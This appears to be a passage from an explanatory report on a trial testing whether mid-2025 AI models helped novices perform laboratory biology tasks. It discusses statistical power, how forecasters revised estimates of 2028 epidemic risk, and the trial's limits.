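Hong and colleagues calculated how often a trial like theirs would detect a real effect. If AI tripled the odds of success on the core tasks, the trial would find a significant difference about 73% of the time, and if it doubled them, only about 36% of the time. These figures give the likelihood ratio for a result that isn't significant, assuming that such a result would come up about 95% of the time if AI made no difference:

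| If AI... | Probability of no significant result | Likelihood ratio against "no difference" |
|---|---:|---:|
| triples the odds | 27% | 0.28 |
| doubles the odds | 64% | 0.67 |

Someone who thought tripling and no difference equally probable should now put tripling at about 22%. If she had instead thought doubling and no difference equally probable, she should now put doubling at about 40%, a small change from 50%. The actual result is slightly stronger evidence for no difference than these figures reflect, because the group with AI did a little worse.

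### How far the trial should move the estimate

Suppose a forecaster puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.7% if AI triples beginners' odds and at 0.2% if it makes no difference. If she thinks tripling is 20% likely, her overall estimate is 0.3%. After the trial, she should lower the probability of tripling to about 6.6%, which lowers her overall estimate to about 0.23%. Her risk estimate falls by less than a quarter, even though the probability of tripling falls by two thirds, because 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3% would remain even if AI made no difference.

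The real forecasters' revisions were about this size. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk in 2028, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By then they had also seen one another's forecasts, which may partly explain why their estimates were closer together than before.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, but the question was about 2028. The result would justify lowering the 2028 estimate much further only if beginners failed for reasons that better AI won't remove. Many biologists stress *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people get from practice and can't easily learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which fits the explanation that beginners failed because they lacked this knowledge.

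Other results point to bad advice. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent incorrect advice. In their comparison, a mid-2025 model chose the wrong DNA pieces and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial is a poor guide to how much models will help beginners in 2028. But beginners with better advice might still get stuck at a later step, and only another trial could show whether they would.

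The difference between the virology test and the trial is less puzzling if we separate models working alone from people using them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, expert virologists averaged 22% on the test, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by themselves. Beginners using AI scored only 28%, about half what the models achieved alone, even before any laboratory work. However, in research with Scale AI, beginners with AI help did better than trained experts on several computer-based biology tasks.

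The trial could understate how much AI would help a determined attacker. Participants had four hours of training in using AI and could work with it only during sessions, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image. Someone with more time might learn to use it better. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), adds that months after a model's release, other people may build tools that make it more useful.

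The trial could also overstate the danger. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, made some tasks easier than the real ones and didn't require anyone to combine the steps into one project. An attacker would have none of these advantages and would face the safety filters that the trial had switched off. The trial didn't test whether AI helps trained biologists, who need much less help to become dangerous. The organisers think the trial shows that the present risk is lower than most experts had believed, but that it should be one source of evidence among several.

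Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how a repeat of the trial in 2026 would change their estimates. If 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of those without it did, the median estimate of the risk in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. After seeing the first results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. Most participants in the first study had underestimated AI on the virology test, while most of these forecasters overestimated its help in the laboratory, so forecasts for the next trial could be wrong in either direction. The forecasters recorded both their predictions and how they would revise their estimates, so anyone who runs that trial can check whether they do what they said.
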